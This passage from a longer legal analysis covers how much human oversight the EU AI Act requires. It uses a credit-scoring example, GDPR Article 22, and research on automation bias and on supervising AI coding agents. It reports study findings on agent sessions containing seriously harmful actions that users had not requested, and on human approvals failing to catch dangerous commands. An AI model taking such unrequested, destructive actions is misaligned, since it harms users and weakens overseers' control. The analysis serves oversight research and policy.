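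Teichmann nevertheless finds a safety-engineering standard, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), in the final text. Under ALARP, a company must keep reducing a risk until the burden of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A provider therefore has to make a small software change that prevents a serious failure, but may leave a marginal risk in place if removing it would be enormously expensive or spoil the system's usefulness.

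Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommended ALARP to the negotiators because it lets companies consider cost while still favouring caution. But the Act does not use the phrase, and the Commission objected to ALARP for medical devices in 2010. A bank that stops adding reviewers because they cost too much has a respectable legal argument, but an authority may not accept it.

### What autonomy changes

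Autonomy can remove a check that was useful, for example when refusals go out before an officer has seen them, or one that was useless or harmful. On this view, the level of autonomy alone is not enough to tell whether a system needs more oversight.

The best explanation for why the clause lists autonomy separately from risk is that autonomy affects which forms of oversight can work. Nobody can approve a letter that has already been sent, so anyone overseeing the automatic credit software has to delay the letters, limit what the software may refuse, or find mistakes later and reverse them. The level of autonomy narrows the provider's options, and the residual risk determines how well the chosen option has to perform. This reading gives each term in the clause a purpose, although lawmakers could have stated the distinction much more plainly.

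Teichmann writes that a system with "greater autonomy or impact" needs stricter oversight, but his examples support adjusting oversight to risk better than adjusting it to autonomy. He compares a system that triages emergency patients, which might need people who can intervene in real time, with a lower-impact tool for screening CVs, for which periodic audits and a way to override the result might be enough. The two differ mainly in how severe and how urgent a mistake is, and Teichmann does not establish that the triage system acts more independently. It could even be the less independent of the two, if a nurse confirms every triage decision while the recruiter's software rejects applicants by itself.

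### An illustrative model of harm

A simple model makes the reading more exact. It does not come from the Act, and all its figures are invented:

**R = N × p × S × (1 − d × r)**

- R is the expected harm after oversight.
- N is the number of decisions.
- p is the share of decisions that are wrong.
- S is the severity of the harm from one wrong decision.
- d is the share of errors that a person detects.
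- r is the share of the harm that this person can still avert after detecting an error.

The product N × p × S is the risk before oversight. The part in brackets is the share of that harm oversight fails to prevent.

Suppose the advisory software handles 1,000 applications and wrongly recommends refusal in 1% of them, so N = 1,000 and p = 0.01. Each mistake has a severity of 1. Officers notice 80% of the errors and avert all of the harm in those cases, because no letter has gone out yet. The result is 1,000 × 0.01 × 1 × (1 − 0.8 × 1) = 2, meaning the bank wrongly refuses two people.

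The automatic version is just as accurate but handles 10,000 applications. Monitoring detects half of the errors, and reopening a refused application prevents 60% of the harm on average, since some applicants have already lost the house they wanted. So R = 10,000 × 0.01 × 1 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 70.

Expected harm is 35 times as high, but autonomy accounts for only part of the increase. The larger number of decisions multiplies the harm by ten, since expected harm would be 20 if officers could study all 10,000 applications as carefully as before. The weaker oversight multiplies it by another 3.5, raising an individual applicant's expected harm from 0.002 to 0.007. The Act does not specify whether to compare total harm or the risk to each person, and a bank with many customers would prefer the comparison per person.

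What would bring the total back to 2?

- **Better testing and design alone.** With the same monitoring, the error rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.029%, or fewer than three wrong decisions in 10,000.
- **Better oversight alone.** The product d × r would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.98. People would have to catch almost every error and undo almost all the harm, which is impossible if many effects are irreversible.
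- **Both together.** The provider could cut the error rate to 0.1%, and the bank could hold letters back until staff had searched for errors. If they found 80% of the errors in time to avert all the harm, R would again be 2.

Built-in limits can also reduce the risk, especially where some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applications are for mortgages, and wrongly refusing one is ten times as severe as wrongly refusing another loan. With monitoring alone, total harm is 133, with 70 from the mortgages and 63 from the other loans. If the software cannot refuse a mortgage until an officer has studied the file, and officers again catch 80% of mistakes in time, harm from the mortgages falls to 20. Total harm then falls by more than a third, to 83, although the limit applies to only a tenth of the decisions.

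In the model, the same increase in autonomy can also either raise or lower the remaining harm. With 10,000 applications, an error rate of 1% and a severity of 1 throughout, the remaining harm is 20 when careful officers approve each refusal, 70 when the system is automatic with monitoring, and 90 when hurried officers notice only one error in ten. Moving to the automatic version therefore increases harm at a bank with careful officers and reduces it at a bank with hurried ones.

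The formula leaves out the mistakes that overseers introduce when they overturn correct outputs. Oversight can also make a system less useful. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite guidance on medical devices under which a manufacturer need not reduce an electrosurgical tool's power so far that it no longer works properly. An approval step that delays urgent treatment could similarly make a system less useful.

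Taken literally, the formula would let a provider remove human oversight if errors were rare enough. At an error rate of 0.02%, the automatic version has an expected harm of 2 without any oversight. The Expert Group's rule that systems with less oversight need more testing follows the same logic. But Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee every high-risk system, so the formula can only determine how much oversight to add beyond that minimum.

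### Rights in a calculation

Any sum of harms does not by itself show who suffers them. If the automatic version leaves an expected harm of 70, the people harmed could be spread at random among the applicants, or nearly all of them could be on parental leave. R is the same in both cases, but the second may well involve unlawful discrimination.

The difficulty comes from the Act's definition of risk, which combines probability with severity. As Mahler explains in the volume by Raue and colleagues, this suits product safety, where engineers can estimate risks from failure rates and the usual consequences of accidents. But the Act, though built on product safety law, also covers "risks to fundamental rights", which lawyers do not normally assess this way. Lawyers argue about whether an interference is justified, and they consider dignity, fairness and accountability, which have no natural unit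 of measurement.

Proportionality has a stricter meaning in rights law than in business, so appealing to it does not remove the difficulty. In her chapter on the Act's prohibited practices for Raue and colleagues, Patricia García Majado points out that a limit on fundamental rights must be necessary and must serve a recognised general interest or protect the rights of others. Saving money on reviewers does not obviously meet this test, however much a bank saves.

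Part of the objection is mistaken, because the formula does not trade rights against efficiency. R has no term for the bank's savings, so cheaper lending cannot offset even one wrongful refusal. Efficiency matters only when someone decides how much remaining harm is acceptable, and every reading requires that decision. Even a bank that has an officer approve each refusal accepts the mistakes that officers miss, unless it refuses no one.

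Rights can also limit which arrangements the provider may consider, rather than being weighed alongside other harms. The provider would first rule out every arrangement with unlawful results, then compare the rest by expected harm. Teichmann leans towards this approach. The Act has no numerical threshold for bias or loss of privacy, but he thinks bias that produces systematic discrimination would probably be an unacceptable residual risk because it conflicts with the right to non-discrimination. A bank's oversight therefore has to include someone who compares refusals between groups.

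The replies are less convincing where a right requires human involvement for its own sake. Antje von Ungern-Sternberg, introducing the volume by Raue and colleagues, suggests that fundamental rights prevent AI from replacing some human tasks entirely, such as communication with a judge in a courtroom. Reducing an AI system's error rate would not give a defendant a hearing. Supporters of the risk-based reading can answer that such limits come from the rights themselves and apply regardless of what Article 14 requires. That is a fair answer for court proceedings, where the right to a hearing is well established. It is less helpful when a loan is refused, because the applicant may also want a person to listen but has a weaker claim to one.

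### Numbers that providers rarely have

A provider can count decisions, but it often has to guess the other quantities, such as the error rate. To show with 95% confidence that a system is wrong in no more than 0.029% of cases, a provider would have to test it on about 10,500 representative cases without a mistake. It would also need to know the right answer in each case, which a bank cannot know for the people it refused. A recession could make the result out of date within months.

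The overseers' performance is even harder to predict, because the provider has to identify oversight measures before it knows which staff will apply them. Suppose the provider of the automatic version can say only that people will detect between 20% and 80% of errors and avert between 30% and 90% of the harm from the errors they detect. With 10,000 decisions, an error rate of 1% and a severity of 1, expected harm is between 28 and 94. If the error rate could be between 0.5% and 2%, the range widens to between 14 and 188. A provider could therefore call its oversight generous or inadequate by choosing different assumptions.

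However, some useful comparisons need much less information. If a bank compares two forms of oversight for the same software and the same applications, N, p and S are identical and cancel out. Only d and r matter, as long as both forms are equally good at catching severe and minor mistakes. The bank can estimate d by planting known errors in a test environment, as AESIA suggests, and r from the results of reopened applications. It might then find, for example, that hurried approval leaves 90% of the harm and monitoring leaves 70%, without knowing the total. The bank would know which form is better, but not whether that form is good enough.

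Precise totals may also be unnecessary. Fraser and Bello y Villarino compare the judgment with negligence law, in which courts consider the likelihood and severity of harm, the burden of precautions, and their effect on the usefulness of the activity. Courts rarely calculate this and mostly try to avoid an obvious disproportion between the risk and the effort to control it. A bank can't use a formula to determine whether it needs eight reviewers or eleven, but one employee glancing at a dashboard that covers 10,000 credit refusals a day would probably fail such a test on any plausible figures.

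For cases in between, Fraser and Bello y Villarino would favour caution when there is uncertainty. A provider could start by assuming the highest plausible error rate and the lowest plausible detection rate, and recommend lighter oversight only when evidence from actual use justified it. New systems would then usually need the most oversight, whatever their autonomy, because the least is known about them.

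Caution is difficult to guarantee when the same company estimates the risk and pays for the precautions. Fraser and Bello y Villarino warn that commercial providers have an interest in resolving uncertainties in whichever way lowers their costs. According to StandICT.eu, the planned harmonised standard on risk management will cover fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and a key task is to define acceptable residual risk. Such a standard could make providers explain their assumptions, but it cannot supply error rates that nobody has measured.

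## The least oversight the Act allows

A bank would have to keep some human oversight of its credit software even if it could show that the software almost never makes mistakes. This minimum has to come from the provisions around the commensurate clause, because the clause itself does not set one. Some of those provisions are fixed, and others leave considerable room for adjustment.

### Effective oversight by people with authority

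Article 14(1) unconditionally requires that natural persons be able to oversee every high-risk system effectively while it is in use, but nobody has to watch it all day. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for failed oversight, interprets Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that one be present. That seems right, provided that the override comes in time. An overseer who arrives at nine in the morning may be enough for automatic credit software that sends refusals overnight, if the bank can reopen them without loss to the applicant. That overseer would be too late to correct an insulin pump that starts giving wrong doses at night.

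Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the requirement for effective oversight becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether the measures work. They worry that providers will treat the ability "to remain aware" of automation bias as a duty to print a warning, and they want measures that make the bias less likely. Read literally, paragraph 4(b) covers only awareness, so their argument depends on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. A provider that breaches the requirement risks a substantial fine.

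Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The word "necessary" lets the level vary, so the person overseeing a bank's tool for small overdrafts may need less training than the person overseeing its mortgage decisions, but the bank must have an overseer for both.

According to *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), human involvement often makes no difference to the outcome because the overseers lack time, training or the formal authority to overrule the system. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have training and authority, as well as "support", which can reasonably include time. Oversight by a loan officer who has 25 seconds per file, or who needs her manager's permission to depart from a score, therefore probably falls below the minimum, even if the software has an override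 button.

### Whether a provider may leave out an ability

Article 14(4) is more flexible. It requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do the five things it lists, from understanding the system to stopping it. This qualifier could allow a provider to leave out some of these abilities, or it may only allow the provider to adjust how it delivers each one.

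There are good reasons to think a provider may leave out an ability on the list. The phrase comes before the whole list and qualifies "enabled", so on an ordinary reading, overseers need an ability only where it is appropriate. The phrase would also add little to some items if it merely allowed different methods of delivery, because those items already allow them. The overseer may stop the system with a button "or a similar procedure", and interpretation tools are only an example of what can help someone understand an output.

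Some abilities may also be impossible to provide. For example, software might close a valve in a gas network within milliseconds of detecting a dangerous rise in pressure. Nobody could override that closure before it happened, although paragraph 4(d) refers to overriding an output "in any particular situation". If the Act required every ability in every case, it might be illegal to sell such a system, even though it prevents explosions.

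The first argument against leaving out one of the listed abilities is the purpose of the list. Paragraph 4 opens with the words "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", so its flexibility has to serve effective oversight. The abilities also depend on one another. Corrêa and colleagues divide them into understanding the system and acting on it, and count monitoring as part of acting. An overseer has to understand a score to judge whether to reverse a refusal, and that judgement has no effect without the power to reverse it. Lawmakers also left out Parliament's proposed exception to the stop button, which suggests that they did not want providers to drop the button easily, though they may have thought that "appropriate" already covered such cases.

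A provider can also scale the five abilities considerably without dropping any. The Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), based on the Commission's original proposal, interpreted each ability at technical, socio-technical and governance levels. The table gives invented examples for the credit software.

| Ability | A light version | A demanding version |
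|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | A summary of known weaknesses and a monthly error report | Training on the model, and daily refusal rates for different groups |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A reminder on the screen | Regular tests with planted errors, followed by feedback |
| Interpret the output | A key explaining what each score means | The main factors behind each score |
| Disregard, override or reverse | An officer can depart from a single score | An overseer can find and reopen every refusal that a fault has affected |
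| Intervene or stop | An officer can close the program | An overseer can halt all letters at once and switch to manual processing |

The light versions might be enough for advisory software that handles small overdrafts, but they would not be enough for automatic mortgage refusals. Even for the overdraft software, Laux and Ruschemeier would probably want more than a reminder about automation bias.

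On balance, a provider may leave out an ability only if it would be useless, impossible to provide or dangerous, and only if the remaining abilities still make oversight effective. Cost can justify a simpler version, but not removing every means of correcting the system. Danger will seldom justify leaving out the stop function, because paragraph 4(e) requires only that the system can halt "in a safe state". For an insulin pump, that could mean returning to a preset dose.

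The words "when technically feasible" in Article 14(3)(a) qualify only measures built into the system. If the provider cannot build in a reliable check for unusual applications, it has to identify something the bank can do instead, such as rereading a sample of refusals. The qualification therefore affects where the oversight measures come from, but not the standard they must meet together. It also refers to technical feasibility, so a provider cannot rely on it merely because a feature is expensive.

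### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) sets the clearest minimum in Article 14. It covers the remote biometric identification systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, such as software that compares faces in camera footage with a database. It does not cover systems used only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone.

At least two qualified people must have "separately verified and confirmed" a match before the deployer acts on it. One of them may be the person operating the system, according to recital 73.

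The word "separately" greatly affects how many false matches get through. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1% of them. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and simply agrees, the figure stays at 10%. Real reviewers will probably do worse than 1% even when they work apart, because two faces that look alike can fool both of them. Requiring both to agree also loses more correct matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of them, almost 10% are lost.

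The exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum applies only where EU or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate. A police force cannot make that judgment itself. Without such a law, it needs two people like any other deployer, so the rule may differ between member states. Where the exception applies, the rest of Article 14 still does too, and one person may still have to confirm a match if less oversight would not be commensurate with the risks. Articles 5(3) and 26(10) also prohibit police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match.

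Lawmakers therefore used proportionality both to tighten and to relax oversight within a single paragraph. They set a stricter requirement because a wrong match can have serious consequences, but in fields where a wrong match could lead to an arrest, they allowed other laws to remove the requirement if it would be too burdensome. The exception gives some support to the view that the burden of oversight counts when deciding what is proportionate. But it leaves that decision to legislators, so it is a poor precedent for a provider that wants to reduce oversight on its own judgment.

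### Limits and monitors without a person

A provider might try to satisfy Article 14 with technology alone. It could set a fixed limit on the size of loans the credit software may refuse, and add a second program that suspends the software whenever refusals rise abnormally. Technology sometimes works better than human oversight. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of monitoring electricity distribution, which involves more information than people can process.

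But paragraph 1 requires oversight by natural persons, and recital 73 pairs built-in constraints with competent overseers. A limit that nobody can revise or an alarm that nobody receives gives no one the abilities in paragraph 4. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and able to monitor operations consciously and intervene where necessary, to reduce the risks substantially. An engineer who set the loan limit two years ago and has since left the company does not meet this definition.

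People can still exercise much of their oversight by setting limits in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that such oversight is compatible with Article 14's requirement of effectiveness, and that providers may have to design for it if reacting to an agent's behaviour is not effective enough. However, it treats advance limits as a complement to reactive oversight and leaves open who should be responsible for setting them. Engineers could oversee the gas valve by choosing the trigger pressure, reviewing every closure and changing the setting if the valve closed too often, even though they could not intervene in a given millisecond.

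The same applies to records that software generates about its own supervision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) concludes that a structured record can be evidence of oversight under Articles 14 and 26 but does not fulfil the duties in those articles. A log might show that the monitoring program suspended the credit software at 3 a.m. To show effective human oversight, the bank would also need evidence that someone could understand why, check the affected refusals and decide whether to restart the software. The least demanding lawful arrangement probably combines automatic limits and alerts with a qualified person who can respond before the harm becomes irreversible.

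### When no feasible oversight is enough

Teichmann takes Article 9(5) to mean that a provider should not deploy a high-risk system if state-of-the-art measures cannot reduce its residual risk to an acceptable level. Article 14(1) also requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Because providers must ensure that their high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements, a system that fails this one may not lawfully go on the market.

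A system can meet one of these limits and fail the other. A very accurate system might have an acceptable residual risk but fail Article 14(1) because nobody can understand or correct it. A medical device with effective oversight might still injure too many patients and fail Article 9(5). Teichmann treats the remaining risk as tolerable in light of a system's usefulness, which could help a device that saves many lives, but even a useful system needs effective oversight.

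This would not keep valuable products off the market simply because they are faster than people. Paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system, which does not mean they must be able to intervene in every action. They can oversee the gas valve by adjusting, reviewing and disabling it. The prohibition covers only systems that can cause serious and irreversible harm and whose behaviour people can neither adequately limit in advance nor correct in time.

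Even then, the problem lies in the particular design and intended purpose, which the provider can change. A provider that cannot make automatic mortgage refusals safe enough could delay the refusal letters, restrict the software to small overdrafts or sell only the advisory version. If none of these changes works, the provider cannot use the commensurate clause to justify offering only the best oversight it can manage.

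### The separate limit in data protection law

A bank can meet Article 14 and still need more human involvement under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" with legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 applies to personal data whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk, so it matters for credit software but not for a gas valve.

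The leading judgment is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), known as *SCHUFA*. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about a woman to a third party, which then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose the factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

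The Court rejected this division. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Since the score played a determining role, producing it was an automated decision. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank generally could not.

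The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Each exception requires safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision.

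This sets a definite minimum for the bank's automatic version. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision, so the bank needs one of the exceptions. It must then have someone who can reconsider a refusal when an applicant asks. No one has to approve each refusal beforehand, but having a single employee watch overall refusal rates would not be enough.

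Article 22 may also cover the advisory version. If the bank buys its scores from an outside agency and its officers nearly always follow them, the agency's scoring may fall under the article even though an officer signs each refusal. The Court set no percentage for how often officers must follow the scores. Its reasoning about a gap in protection concerned three separate parties, so it applies less directly to a bank that calculates its own scores. Such a bank could still face the simpler argument that a decision remains automated when an officer signs it without reading it. Corrêa and colleagues cite older guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, under which a review is a "token gesture" unless the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

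In 2021, EU data protection authorities suggested that qualified human oversight could help ensure compliance with Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier caution that meeting Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) of the AI Act does not guarantee such compliance, because the Court looks at the whole process by which the applicant was refused. Conversely, an officer who carefully decides each case may take the decision outside Article 22, but if nobody monitors the software for wider faults, the bank may still lack the oversight that Article 14 is meant to ensure.

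Article 22 may change, because the Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of a wider reform separate from the Omnibus on AI. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that an early Council compromise appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations between the institutions could begin only once Parliament had settled its own position.

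## What happens to human oversight as automation increases

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, but whether they can is partly an empirical question. People who argue for more oversight of autonomous systems assume that extra checks catch extra mistakes, while those who argue for lighter oversight assume that someone watching from outside will notice when something goes wrong. A provider that adjusts oversight to residual risk needs to know what share of mistakes its overseers catch. Psychologists were studying these questions in aviation and industrial control decades before the Act.

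### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which tends to be the hardest part, such as noticing a failure and taking over. According to the blog essay *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), she also saw that people who watch a smoothly running system get little practice at controlling it and lose track of what it is doing. The essay cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot suddenly disengaged, pilots with too little practice at flying by hand made wrong decisions, and 228 people died.

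A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and three co-authors found that more automation improved routine performance, but people understood the situation less well and recovered less well when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. A bank's software crosses that line when it goes from displaying an applicant's payment history to recommending a refusal. Both versions of the credit software have crossed it, so the finding is a warning about the advisory version too.

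Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, calls the same trade-off a conundrum. The more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to notice a problem and take over successfully. If she is right, more autonomous systems are less likely to have capable overseers even though they need them more. This is a stronger argument for giving overseers training and regular practice than for having them watch for longer.

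People find it hard to keep watching for rare events. Between 1948 and 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for rare, irregular movements of the hand, and their detection rate fell steeply within the first half hour. Sterz and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to the job rather than the person. They consider oversight of a fleet of driverless vehicles ineffective if the work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

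Alerts spare people from watching all the time, but they can make people worse at noticing faults that trigger no alert. In a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka and colleagues, some participants had an automated aid that occasionally failed to warn them. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* reports that they missed 41% of events, while participants without the aid missed only 3%. The aid did not act by itself, so people can rely too much even on a system with very little autonomy. Similarly, a bank employee who waits for an alert that refusals have doubled in some district may be worse at noticing a fault that triggers no alert than if he had no alerts at all.

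These are laboratory tasks, and a loan officer's work is more varied than watching a dial. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* reports that researchers have also found over-reliance on automated advice in fields such as medicine, recruitment and public administration. This over-reliance has technical, psychological and social causes that can interact, so the degree of automation is only one influence on how well people oversee a system.

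### An experiment on approving each command

Approval can become a habit. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, paused for minor faults so often that operators pressed a key to continue many times a day. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died. Software errors caused the overdoses, and nobody can tell from the accidents alone how many a more attentive operator would have prevented, but an experiment can measure that kind of effect.

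Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software for its user. By default it used to ask permission before each action. In August 2026 its maker, Anthropic, changed the default for many subscribers to "auto mode", in which a second program checks each action and blocks any that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

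The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. From the published figures one can work out how often the two agreed:

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' approval to the automated check would therefore have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937.

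The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may come from differences between testers, since those who click quickly probably reach 50 prompts sooner. Fatigue cannot be the main reason for the poor overall result, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

The experiment has clear limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and people may read more carefully when a mistake could delete their files. A loan officer also knows the subject and has a whole file to study, while someone approving a single command on a screen often has very little context. Most importantly for Article 14, the experiment compared human approval with a program, not with human monitoring. It is good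 evidence that approving every step can be a weak check, but it gives no reason to think that a person who monitors would do better.

The result is a problem for anyone who wants to increase oversight of autonomous systems by repeating the same check. If each reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are independent, two reviewers catch about 25%, and a company would need 16 to match the automated check. In practice it would need more, because reviewers tend to overlook the same things.

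The evidence on extra layers of approval is similar. DORA, a research programme on software development, studied companies in which an outside board must approve changes to software. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, DORA's analysis of more than 23,000 samples found no link between these boards and more stable systems, although the boards delayed the work. This finding is weaker than an experimental result because companies with unreliable software may be the most likely to set up such boards, which would hide some of the boards' benefit.

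### Reviewers over several months

A permission prompt takes seconds, whereas reviewing code resembles a loan officer's work more closely. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The 400 reviewers had each done at least ten such reviews during about seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The change from the first tenth of their reviews to the last tenth was larger:

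| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Reviewers varied considerably around the average. About half became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the pattern, meaning that reviewers look less carefully after many good experiences. The agents' code may instead have improved, which would make approving more of it sensible. The study has no direct measure of code quality, so it cannot rule this out.

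Some of the evidence for habituation also has other possible explanations. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But approval could have risen only for AI code because that code improved. Comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most, which may be because they were making less effort or because good code needs fewer comments. The strongest evidence for habituation is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. If better agents were the cause, the date should be the better predictor. However, the two effects are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience as the months pass.

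If habituation is even part of the explanation, a bank cannot assume that officers who studied every file during a trial will still do so a year later. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and re-examining long runs of approvals. Both measures improve the quality of oversight without increasing the number of checks, and a bank would need them however autonomous its software was.

### How people supervise agents in practice

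When people can choose how to supervise an agent, many stop approving each step. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code. According to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises the study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 or more. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.

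CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a repost of the main findings, describes experienced users as letting the agent run and "intervening only when needed". In oversight terms, they have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. One reason they interrupt more is probably that they no longer approve each step, so they can't reject a bad one before it happens.

This evidence shows what people prefer more than what works. An interruption may prevent a disaster or merely reflect a change of mind, and the interruption rate does not measure how many mistakes people let pass. The comparison is also between newer and more experienced users, and those who keep using an agent may have been comfortable with its autonomy from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a fuller repost, adds that the default settings at the time required approval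 of every action, so some of the change may be users adjusting the product to their taste. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, so it would be wrong to conclude that people always intervene more as they gain experience.

Changing the default greatly reduces how often people check on the agent. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

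How closely people review an agent's work also seems to depend on what they are asked to review. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts a task. Users may reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the plan was dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a decision about the whole task than with one of its many steps. A bank might similarly have senior staff examine the rules for refusing mortgages, which they can discuss and change, before asking them to sign a thousand refusal letters.

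Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for that mode would fall without any gain in safety. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

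### Longer tasks

The length of the tasks that AI can complete is growing quickly. The research organisation METR tracks it with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for an agent using GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing software tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also written for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

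METR explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time horizon therefore does not measure how long a model can safely work alone. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a definite test of success. Agents do worse on messier work, so the figure does not apply to lending or medicine.

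Longer tasks make approval harder to organise. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at a task that would take a skilled person 16 hours. Someone who approves only the finished product has to check two working days' worth of work to find out whether this attempt failed. Someone who approves every step may face hundreds of prompts, and Anthropic's testers became less attentive after 50. Approving the plan and a few intermediate results avoids both extremes, but an error may go unnoticed until the next approval.

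*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Evidence that people could monitor last year's model is therefore a poor reason to reduce oversight of its successor.

### Whether lighter oversight catches rare errors

Lighter oversight often means that people examine a sample of outputs. Suppose the bank gives its officers a random 5% of all refusals to check, and they have enough time to notice 80% of the errors in them. They then have a 4% chance (0.05 × 0.8) of catching any particular wrong refusal. But if one fault causes 100 wrong refusals a day, they will catch at least one on about 98% of days. Whether they recognise it as part of a pattern depends on their training.

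Even poor approval can catch more isolated errors than careful sampling. Officers who open every file but notice only 13.6% of errors, as the testers did with dangerous commands, would catch more than three times as many isolated mistakes as the officers with the 5% sample. To catch as many by sampling, the bank would need officers to read 17% of refusals carefully. If the hurried officers' detection rate fell to 5%, a sample of just over 6% would be enough. Like monitoring, sampling therefore finds recurring faults much more reliably than isolated ones.

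A bank can improve on a random sample by choosing cases where a person is likely to help. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software uses it, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. In experiments on certain tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer.

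The method suits a diagnosis with twenty possibilities better than a loan decision with two. If the set contains both "grant" and "refuse", the officer learns only that the software is unsure. If the software proposes a single wrong answer, nobody sees the case. The chosen probability limits how often the set omits the right answer on average across all cases, but most omissions could still fall on one small group of applicants.

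### Whether anyone can measure the detection rate

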